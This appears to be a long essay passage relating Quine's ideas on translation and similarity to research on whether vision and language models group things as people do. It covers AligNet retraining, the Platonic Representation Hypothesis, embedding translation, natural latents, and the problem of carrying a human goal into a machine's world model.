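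*Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), the first report on these judgments, found that networks agreed with people most on class boundaries and least on coarse-grained triplets. People also agreed with each other most, and answered fastest, on class boundaries. Most people may not share an answer when the three pictures show a lemon, a telephone box and a gazelle.

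Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used judgments from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. ViT-L, a large network trained on ImageNet labels, agreed with the majority on 94 per cent of the class-boundary triplets but on only 35 per cent of the coarse-grained ones, little better than guessing. It could tell whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing, but the distances it put between kinds had almost no relation to how similar people judged them to be. In a similar but smaller network, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

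Given this result, an informant and a network may agree about which things are rabbits but disagree about what rabbits resemble. A translator could easily match their words for "rabbit" but mistranslate any word that covers several kinds, such as "animal" or "pest", because she would have to guess how the informant and the network each extend it from examples to new cases.

### Retraining networks on human choices

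The same paper describes an attempt to teach networks a more human standard, in a method called AligNet, which appeared in the journal *Nature* in November 2025. Training a large network directly on THINGS works badly, because the collection has too few pictures. The network soon fits those few closely and loses abilities it had before. The researchers got round this in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a network trained on photographs and captions, and fitted a transformation to its representations using the THINGS judgments. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent.
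2. They used this adjusted network as a teacher. It sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters, and the researchers drew ten million triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher supplied the probability of each of the three answers.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

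The table shows the students' agreement, before and after retraining, with the majority on Levels. The row for people shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

| | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (trained on labels) | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| SigLIP, smaller version (photographs and captions) | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
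| DINOv1 (photographs only) | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2 (photographs only) | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

Retraining helped most with coarse-grained triplets, where the networks had done worst. It also brought all the students to about the same level, although they had started far apart. Born and colleagues had reported that networks trained on captions matched people best on coarse-grained triplets, while networks trained on photographs alone did best on fine-grained ones. The results from before retraining only partly support this. DINOv1 leads on fine-grained triplets, but both DINO networks also beat the caption-trained SigLIP on coarse-grained ones.

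After retraining, all four networks agreed with the majority on coarse-grained triplets more often than an individual person did. Each person has their own habits, while a model trained on the choices of thousands of people learns what is usual, so its higher agreement does not mean that it judges similarity in a more human way than people do. Someone who knew the most common answer to every survey question would also match the majority more often than an ordinary respondent.

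The human judgments seem to account for much of the networks' agreement with people. Students that learned from a teacher never fitted to people scored between 49 and 59 per cent on coarse-grained triplets. The researchers also asked people about cases where a retrained network and one that lacked the human judgments gave different answers. Every participant agreed more often with the network that had learned from human judgments.

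Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer to choose when the answer is less clear. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.48 and 0.51 after.

In another set of judgments, where people had rated the similarity of pictures within a single category, retraining brought the networks closer to people on animals and cars but made no apparent difference on fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains more animals and vehicles than fruits or furniture. If so, a network acquires human standards of similarity mainly where people have supplied examples, and a good score on one category is weak evidence about another.

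Another test is closer to Quine's idea of a similarity standard, which shows in how a learner extends what it has learned. The researchers showed each network a single labelled example of every category and tested how well it labelled new pictures. Retraining improved the results in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a collection of pet breeds, DINOv2's score rose to 2.7 times its original value. One would expect this if people's categories follow their similarity standards. A learner with standards like theirs needs few examples to guess how a human teacher will label new cases, just as the linguist needed only one or two rabbits.

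### Models that answer in words

A multimodal language model accepts pictures and text and replies in text, so it can take the odd-one-out test much as a person does, and researchers don't have to choose a layer to read. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed the Levels triplets to two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model which picture in each triplet was least similar to the other two, and told it to answer before explaining.

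| Kind of triplet | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 55% | 61% |
| Fine-grained | 59% | 61% |
| Class-boundary | 89% | 90% |

The stronger model agreed with the majority on coarse-grained triplets about as often as one person did, although it had not been through the AligNet retraining. It did less well than a person on fine-grained triplets, and less well than the retrained vision networks on coarse-grained ones. These models learn from an enormous amount of text that people have written, which evidently passes on many human ways of grouping things, but two models are too few to show how much of the difference between them and the older networks comes from text. Google has since replaced both models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems available now.

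### Similarity that changes with the scene

All the comparisons so far give each picture a fixed place in the network's similarity space, but people's judgments are less fixed. Goodman's thirsty person groups the glasses differently from a person who only looks at them, and an experiment published in 2026 shows a similar effect with photographs.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used judgments in which people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the one in the middle. Each answer was turned into triplets made up of the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, with the middle picture as context. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, and the context is a deer. A network with fixed distances paired the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles,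 and rejected the dog. People had rejected the canoe, presumably because the deer drew their attention to animals.

The researchers then let the similarity between two pictures depend on the context c:

s(x, y | c) = xᵀ A(c) y

Here x and y are the lists for the two pictures, and A(c) is a grid of weights that a small additional network computes from the context picture. With the deer as context, the weights emphasise what the dog and the horse share. This improved predictions of human choices by up to 15 per cent over a network with fixed weights. It helped networks both with and without AligNet training, so even a network retrained on millions of triplets had lacked something that people use.

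The gain should not be taken as a measure of human flexibility alone. People in this experiment compared each picture with the one in the middle rather than choosing an odd one out, so a model that ignores the middle picture lacks part of the question. The result does support Goodman's complaint that a claim of similarity has to specify the respect in which things are similar. Two people who agree about the dog, the canoe and the cart do so partly because they are comparing them with the same deer, and a comparison of people with machines has to give both the same pictures.

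### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

A model that scores high on photographs of ordinary objects may not do as well on stranger pictures. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. ViT-B, the network size used for most of the AligNet students, reduces it to a list of 768 numbers. There are far more possible pictures than possible lists, so some different pictures must produce the same list. Two different inputs that a model represents identically are called *model metamers*. The term comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

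Some metamers are harmless because people cannot tell the pictures apart either. A network differs from people when it has the same list for two pictures that any person would distinguish, such as one of a rabbit and one that looks to people like coloured noise. The network then treats the two pictures as the same for every purpose that depends on those lists. No linear transformation can separate them, because applying the same weights to identical lists gives identical results. The odd-one-out test would not reveal the problem unless a triplet included such a pair, and THINGS contains only photographs of recognisable objects.

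A 2022 study by Jagadeesh and Gardner, cited by Muttenthaler and colleagues, compared people's odd-one-out choices with the representations in neural networks and with brain activity. The networks' representations separated pictures of different categories but did not separate natural pictures from artificially scrambled ones. The measured brain activity had the same limitation. This result therefore counts against the networks as models of what people can see, but it does not show that the networks encode pictures differently from the part of the brain that was measured. People may draw on information that the measurements missed.

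ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to label wrongly and people label more accurately. Retraining with AligNet raised the score of every network tested on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This suggests that some of the mistakes come from a difference between the networks' similarity space and the human one, and that retraining corrects part of that difference.

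### Whether the best-fitting network is the right one

Networks agree with people much more often after researchers fit a transformation to human judgments. This could be because the networks already grouped things as people do, with only minor differences of emphasis, or because the fitting gave them a human way of grouping that they had lacked.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, devised a way to test how well such tests distinguish one network from another. They first fitted a separate transformation to each of 20 vision networks, using 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS. Several networks came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and no single one was significantly better than the rest. This is reason for caution about such tests, since the networks had different architectures and had been trained on different tasks.

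They then replaced the people with one of the 20 fitted networks, which answered a new set of triplets, and varied its answers at random about as much as people's vary. Starting again from the original representations of all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the answers, they fitted new transformations to these answers. They tested each network on pictures it had not been fitted to and recorded which predicted the answers best. If the method worked, it should have been the network that had produced them.

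They repeated this 600 times for each number of triplets, using each network in turn as the source. A random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. The method found the true source less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000, a typical size for an experiment. With 4.2 million, it still succeeded less than 80 per cent of the time, and adding ten more networks lowered this to about 70 per cent. Even on the easier question of whether the source had learned from labels, from captions or from photographs alone, the method was right only 73.7 per cent of the time.

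A network can predict another network's answers better than that network can itself because each must find its weights again from a limited number of noisy answers. A list of 768 numbers needs a grid of 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. Some networks needed large changes to their similarity space before they matched people at all. After those changes, their answers were closer to the original space of some other network than to their own, so the other network needed less change to fit them. One version of CLIP, a network trained on captions, was wrongly identified as the source especially often. Differences in the number of weights were not the main cause, since giving every network a grid of the same size did not help.

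Without fitted weights, it was easier to tell which network had produced the answers, but the networks predicted people's similarity judgments poorly. More freedom to adjust the weights improved the predictions but made the networks harder to tell apart.

A linguist choosing between translation manuals is in a similar position. Each manual starts from different assumptions, and she can adjust it until it fits what the natives say. If two manuals fit equally well, that gives her no reason to prefer either, and a manual that can be adjusted enough will fit even if it started from a poor guess. The transformation works much like her analytical hypotheses, because it is fitted to the behaviour and also determines the rest of the scheme.

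The simulation resembles Quine's case but differs from it in two ways. First, the researchers knew which network had produced the answers, so their problem was one of underdetermination. Quine held that the choice between manuals is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which is right. Second, the fitted networks give different answers to some triplets, so a better choice of pictures would probably separate them, whereas Quine's rival manuals would fit the evidence equally well whatever scenes were chosen.

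The result is a serious problem for a neuroscientist who takes the best-fitting network as a model of how the brain works, because the wrong network often fits best. Quine's harmony makes no claim about mechanism, so it would not have troubled him that 20 unlike networks predict human choices about equally well. But harmony also has to hold for new scenes, and networks that agree about nearly all the tested triplets can have quite different similarity spaces. Quine would have reason to care about this, because such networks may disagree about pictures unlike any in THINGS.

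Avitan and Golan also point out that in a real experiment the true source is never among the candidates, because no network is a human brain. A method that often fails to identify the true source even when it is a candidate offers little assurance when it is not. Their recommendations include testing networks on pictures unlike those used for fitting, especially pictures chosen because the networks disagree about them.

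## Could machines come to share our standards without our ancestry?

A network's agreement with people about the tested pictures gives us little reason to expect agreement about the next one. Quine had reason to expect two people to keep agreeing because they share an environment and an ancestry. A network has no ancestors, but it learns from the same world as we do, that world may have a structure that any good learner would pick up, and people choose and label most of what it learns from. Any of these might partly replace shared ancestry as a reason to expect continued agreement.

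### One world, one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learns to predict either of them well enough would end up modelling the reality that produces them. If this is right, a sufficiently good predictor will represent the world as other good predictors do, presumably including us, whatever its origins.

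To test the idea, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten pairs whose pictures the vision model places nearest and the ten whose captions the language model places nearest. The pair's score is the fraction of the ten that appear on both lists, so three shared pairs give a score of 0.3, and the final score is the average over all pairs. Like Quine's harmony condition, this measure does not require a common unit for the two sets of distances.

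Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and better vision models agreed more with language models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other. Those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from each other. But the score between vision and language models, which is the average share of neighbours they had in common, reached only 0.16, or fewer than two in ten. Chance gives about 0.01 for 1,024 items, so the agreement was real. The paper leaves open whether the rest is noise or a genuine difference.

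One suggested reason why networks would converge is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A system that only has to find rabbits in one forest can rely on ears or on tails, but if it must also recognise dummies and tell rabbits from hares, some of those options no longer work. Larger networks may also be more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and networks tend to learn simple fits to their data.

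There is a mathematical argument too, for an idealised world. In *contrastive learning*, a common training method, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under some conditions, the best such network measures the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, by

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur close together, and P(a) P(b) is what that chance would be if they were unrelated. Suppose that rabbits appear in 1 per cent of moments, grass in 10 per cent, and both in 0.8 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.1 per cent of moments, so the ratio is 8 and K is 2.1. If waves are as common as grass but coincide with rabbits in only 0.01 per cent of moments, K for rabbits and waves is −2.3. Suppose also that every event leaves exactly one picture and exactly one sentence.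 Then any two pictures coincide as often as the two matching sentences do, and a network that learns from either the pictures or the sentences will arrive at the same similarities.

In this argument, things are similar if they occur together, which is close to what Quine called "proximity" in 1980. Given a rabbit, a lawn and a porpoise, such a network would group the rabbit with the lawn, whereas most people would probably group it with the porpoise. So even if networks converged perfectly on these similarities, they would not necessarily share ours.

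The assumption that each event has one picture and one sentence is also false, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not convey a total solar eclipse. They expected agreement to be limited by what pictures and text have in common, and they found that longer, more descriptive captions did increase agreement.

Their most striking result for Quine's purposes is that two ways of computing distances between colours both gave roughly the layout that people perceive. One used how colour words occur together in text, and the other used how colours occur together in photographs.

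### How fine the agreement is

Later work has weakened the claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Larger networks often represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the score by chance. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so the reported score also tends to rise.

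Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.30 and only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores are above 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. They applied this to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model. For a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the two spaces, the correction lowered the correlation between the score and the language model's skill from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Even among neighbours, the models matched on which items were close but not on how close they were.

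Disagreement about exact distances matters less for Quine than for the Platonic hypothesis, because harmony requires only that the distances come in the same order. But there is evidence that their order does not match very well either.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few. If the collection contains only two cars, each model will pick the other car as the neighbour of the first, because nothing closer exists. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, and the language model the caption of a car of the same make. They repeated the test with more items to choose from, using one vision model and one language model:

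| Items to choose from | Agreement on the ten nearest | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The last row is still far above chance. But the size of the collection cannot explain the whole drop, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of each collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models held steady. The two kinds of model therefore both group cars with cars, but differ on which cars are most alike. The result of Gröger and colleagues also looks weaker, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is again about 1 per cent, a very loose standard for a neighbour.

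Missing information does not seem to be the main cause of the gap between vision and language models. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Using detailed captions, Koepke and colleagues compared the order of all the distances, which is close to what Quine's condition requires. Vision and language models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement that vision models reach with each other. The trend towards better agreement also levelled off, and recent language models that do better on reasoning tests did not agree better with vision models. However, only the language models were improving in this comparison, and the result might change if vision models improved too.

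*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the representations converge to, and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. According to *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), the choice of pictures can also change how much vision and language models agree.

One gap in the evidence probably matters more than these disputes. Natural selection acted on our ancestors' standards through the behavior those standards led to, such as running from a leopard or staying put. Yet *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored the hypothesis for systems that predict the results of actions. Huh and colleagues also conceded that robotics had not shown the same convergence.

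### Translation without an informant

If two systems arrange things in the same shape, we should be able to translate between them without matched examples. Given two maps of the same towns, drawn at different angles and without names, a person could match the towns by the distances between them, provided the pattern was irregular enough.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. They encoded a million passages with one model and a different million with another, so their method, vec2vec, never saw the same passage in both forms. This is a worse position than the radical linguist's, since she can at least say "Gavagai?" and watch what happens. They trained a translator to meet several demands at once:

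- An opposing network, trained to spot translated lists, should fail to tell them from genuine ones.
- A list translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it began.
- Passages that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

They then translated the lists for new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine lists belonged to the same passage. It did 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs produced lists so alike that they hardly needed translating, but for pairs built on different base networks, untranslated lists almost never matched.

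Jha and colleagues reported vec2vec's best result from several training runs, but an engineer without matched examples may be unable to tell which run is best. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) measured the fraction of wrong candidates that lie closer than the right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over runs, vec2vec scored 0.41 on text, while two simpler methods scored almost exactly 0. Text models do seem to have a shared shape, even though vec2vec does not find it reliably.

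Schnaus and colleagues also matched photographs with captions. Their method sorts each set into 30 clusters, pairs the clusters so that the distances between clusters in one set agree as closely as possible with those in the other, and then refines the match item by item. The error averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs. When the photographs and captions came from unrelated collections, the error rose to 0.236. The method found the right sort of scene but seldom the right caption, which fits the finding of Koepke and colleagues that vision and language share only a coarse arrangement.

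The same method also matched brain scans from different people, with an error of 0.033. The materials differ too much to compare this result directly with the one for photographs and captions. But the brain-scan result is evidence for Quine's harmony, because the method matches one person's patterns of activity with another's by their arrangement alone, without pairing any nerve cell with its counterpart.

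However, the method returns a translation whether or not the two spaces have the same shape, and Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell reliably from unmatched data whether the shapes match. A linguist who used it to fit her own similarity space to a porpoise's would get a dictionary even if the shapes differed, so she would need some tested cases to find out if it was any good. If the shapes did match, she would not need many. With 20 matched pairs, the method did as well as or better than five of seven rival methods that had 1,000. A linguist translating another human language may likewise need only a rabbit or two, because the rest of her similarity space already fits the speakers'.

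### Concepts that the world makes available

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has argued that some concepts are *natural abstractions*. In his view, a few facts about a thing carry most of what matters to anything far away from it, so many kinds of mind should find it useful to think in terms of those facts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. They start from Quine's indeterminacy, which they describe as the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures.

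A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, each have such a model. The theorem has these conditions:

1. The agents assign the same probabilities to some set of observations.
2. They agree on a way to divide the set into parts, X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. (This is called *mediation*.)
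4. X₁ alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone. (This is called *redundancy*.)

When the first three conditions hold, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, exactly when the fourth also holds. A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*, such as the temperature of a gas. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about a distant one.

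By mediation, Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once it is known. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, X₁ must therefore determine her latent, and by the same reasoning so must X₂.

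Suppose one large bag holds only white counters and another holds only black ones, and each counter has its own random scratches. Somebody picks a bag and draws two counters from it. The choice of bag is a natural latent because either counter's color identifies it, and the scratches on one counter give no information about the scratches on the other. Bob may think only about the first counter, including its scratches, but he can still work out the bag.

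If only nine counters in ten have the bag's main colour, the bag still explains why the two counters tend to match, but one counter no longer identifies the bag. About 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Bob can use the first counter's colour as his latent and predict the second as well as Alice does, without having a definite view about the bag. If the agents instead draw two handfuls of 100 counters, the more common colour in either handful nearly always identifies the bag. The bag is then approximately a natural latent, and the theorem allows small errors of this kind.

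Two real systems could fail any of these conditions. The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, and a machine that forecasts better than people do makes different ones. But the agents need to agree only about the observations in question.

The agreed division is harder to grant because it brings back Quine's puzzle about shared stimulation. Alice has a retina and Bob has a camera, so it is unclear what X₁ is for both of them. We could take it to be part of a rabbit, as Davidson would, or a pattern of light, as Kemp would. Either way, each agent must get from its own inputs to X₁, and the theorem assumes that both reach the same X₁.

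Mediation can fail because a network trained only to label pictures does not have to predict one half of a picture from the other, so it may contain no latent that connects them. Redundancy fails for many ordinary words. A glimpse of the ears or the hind legs is usually enough to identify a rabbit, but no view of a man's face settles whether he is a bachelor. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent does not always exist. Where one does, it resembles what Quine wanted from an observation sentence, on which every witness can reach a verdict from his own position.

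Even if all the conditions hold, they imply only that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's. They do not specify the function or guarantee harmony, because Bob may still group things differently from Alice. The two learners who had seen one red ball could each have worked out the other's distinctions, yet they extended the word differently.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) more directly addresses how a word spreads to new cases. Hu observes that one line in a dictionary is enough to translate "horse" between peoples who both know horses, but a people without horses would need a long description. On this account, good concepts divide up experience so that the whole can be described briefly. One agent can pass a concept to another by sending a small seed, which the receiver grows into the full concept by running the same procedure on its own experience.

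But it has to be the *same* procedure, so the shared procedure plays the role that Quine gave to the shared innate standard. Preferring short descriptions does not quite remove the difficulty, since the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, the grue hypothesis is shorter than the green one. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long record of experience but can easily decide a choice made after three examples.

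### What people teach the machines

Nearly all the data in these experiments comes from people, who wrote the captions, took the photographs and chose which ones to put on Wikipedia. Koepke and colleagues expect vision and language models to share broad categories because their training data from the internet overlaps. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the convergence comes from the world and how much from the people who made the data.

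Some of the results in Huh and colleagues' paper suggest that teaching matters a great deal. CLIP agreed better with language models than did vision models trained without captions, and it agreed less after further training to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Teaching also explains the colour result, at least for text. People with human eyes wrote the sentences, so a network can learn from them that pink is close to red without ever seeing either. The version that used photographs is better evidence for the influence of the world, although people decide what to photograph. Huh and colleagues add that engineers often aim to build systems that resemble people, so some of the convergence may reflect their choices.

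Training a network on labelled photographs resembles the correction by public words that Quine described, since each label pulls the network's usage towards ours. A network receives millions of these corrections, far more than any child. But they work only on small, unsystematic deviations, and a network's may be large and systematic. A label also corrects only the network's answer, so a network that relies on a different cue from ours receives no correction as long as that cue gives the right answer.

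Retraining on human similarity judgments helped with some categories more than others, and the translators that Jha and colleagues built also generalised unevenly beyond their training data. They learned from questions and Wikipedia passages. On tweets they still found the right match between 53 and 100 per cent of the time, but on medical records they managed only between 1 and 60 per cent for pairs of models with different base networks. The models themselves may well have agreed about the records in some way that the translators missed, since the test measured only the translators. Even so, an engineer who relied on one of these translators would still get wrong matches.

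Human text covers far more than any set of labelled photographs, so models that learn from it probably learn more of the ways we group things. Such text may be the best substitute machines now have for our ancestry. But a network can learn what people have said about rabbits, hares and dummies without acquiring the standard that led people to say it, and the difference would show up in cases nobody has written about.

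### Patterns that people cannot see

We know that some networks have learned a different standard from ours. An *adversarial example* is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network label it differently. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these mistakes, which many researchers had taken for a defect in the networks, were responses to real patterns in the images.

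"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a neural network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole collection of photographs, so the labels looked wrong to any human. A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Only the faint patterns added to the dogs could have taught it about real cats, so such patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

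This is a problem for the hope that a common environment will produce common standards. At least within the collection of photographs, the faint patterns meet Quine's condition that things which seem alike should have similar sequels, because pictures that share them usually have the same correct label. People do not use these patterns, presumably because human eyes cannot pick them out. So a learner can fit its environment very well with a standard that no human has.

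Separately trained networks also tend to pick up the same faint patterns, which helps to explain why a picture altered to mislead one network often misleads others. This suggests that machines share standards of similarity that people do not. Agreement among several networks may therefore be no better evidence about people than agreement between two human linguists is about a porpoise.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. They concluded that the patterns are more like shortcuts suited to one kind of training. This fits the suggestion of Huh and colleagues that a system with many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, and their warning that a system built for one purpose may use shortcuts "detached from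 reality". Broader training may therefore remove some of the standards that people lack. The remaining standards need not be ours, though, since vision and language models with broad training still order things within a category differently from people.

Engineers can also train a network to ignore any change to a picture below a certain size. Such networks rely more on patterns that people can see. But a person has to choose that size, judging by eye which changes are too small to matter.

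## Translating a goal into a system with different standards

People state a machine's goals in terms of their own world model. Someone who tells a machine to keep the rabbits in a field safe assumes a world with rabbits in it. The machine can act on this goal only through a bridge that pairs "rabbit" with something in its own world model, and it then pursues the translated goal. If its standard of similarity differs from ours, several bridges may fit every rabbit anyone has checked and still lead the machine to do different things.

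### Carrying a goal into a new world model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a single agent that replaces its own world model. Suppose its designers told it to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may have no term. It now predicts better but no longer has a well-defined goal. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan anything.

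He proposed looking for a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one, so that the agent can value a new state by the old state it corresponds to. (Where the map is uncertain, the agent averages over the possibilities.) To choose φ he added a map ψ in the other direction, and required the models to make nearly the same predictions when either stands in for the other:

T₁ ≈ ψ T₀ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

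T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions of where an action leads, and A₀ and A₁ are their predictions of what the agent's sensors will register. The agent should be able to translate its situation from the new model into the old one, predict the result there, translate back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same must hold with the two models swapped.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. His search program settled on different maps from different starting points, and the best of ten runs gave the first two rows of this table (rounded):

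| New place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The goal he gave the agent still works in the new corridor, because only the fifth place has any value. The last row adds a goal he did not consider. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" are the same place, so nobody setting the goal would have thought to specify which they meant. They are different places in the new corridor, where the map gives full value to the place next to the right end and half to the third from the left, but the person who set the goal might have wanted either.

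De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and ways of moving. The right end looks the same to the agent under both models, which fixes the two ends of the map, much as observation sentences fix the starting points of a translation manual. A person and a machine have different sensors, so they can't rely on things looking the same to both of them.

### Why simplicity may not decide

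The simplest bridge is the natural choice when several fit, but a bridge's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a human and a machine may have different languages.

Suppose that a person asks a machine to collect green stones. One bridge pairs "green" with the machine's term for green things. Another pairs it with the machine's term for things that are *grue* (green if first examined before some future date, blue otherwise). Both fit every stone examined so far. A common way to prefer simplicity is to give a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "green" is short in the human code and "grue" is short in the machine's, the odds are:

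| | Cost of "green" | Cost of "grue" | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human code | 1 bit | 10 bits | 512 to 1 for green |
| Machine code | 10 bits | 1 bit | 512 to 1 for grue |

The figure of 512 is 2⁻¹ divided by 2⁻¹⁰, or 2⁹. Both learners follow the same rule and choose opposite bridges.

Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. Every stone examined before the date is equally probable under both, so the factor is 1. After a million such stones, the human's odds are still 512 to 1 for green, and the machine's are 512 to 1 for grue.

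Switching from one code to the other changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but this does not help here. If c is the length of a program that translates between the codes, then for any hypothesis h

|L₁(h) − L₂(h)| ≤ c

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two codes. The bound c does not depend on h or on the amount of data. It is usually reassuring, because with enough data a better hypothesis saves more than c bits in describing that data, whichever code the learner uses. But here the two hypotheses describe every early stone equally well, so neither ever saves anything. Nor does the theorem make c small. In the example, a c of 9 bits is enough for the two learners' odds to differ by a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and a program that translated between a person's concepts and a large network's would probably be far longer than 9 bits.

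Stones examined after the date would settle the matter quickly. If a person's verdicts are right 95 times in 100, each one multiplies the odds of green by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After two verdicts the machine would still slightly favour grue, and after a third its odds would be about 13 to 1 for green. But the date stands for any condition that has not yet arisen, and an engineer usually doesn't know what to test because she doesn't know under which condition her bridge would differ from the machine's.

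### What is lost without shared standards

A linguist and her informant already group many observations alike, so each answer tells her about many other cases. Without that shared grouping, she would learn less from each answer. Suppose things vary in 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible kinds. If an answer about one kind told her nothing about any other, then after checking 1,000 kinds she would know nothing about the remaining 1,047,576. A trained network does have a similarity standard, so its answer about one case tells an engineer something about others, but she cannot assume it tells her as much as a person's answer would.

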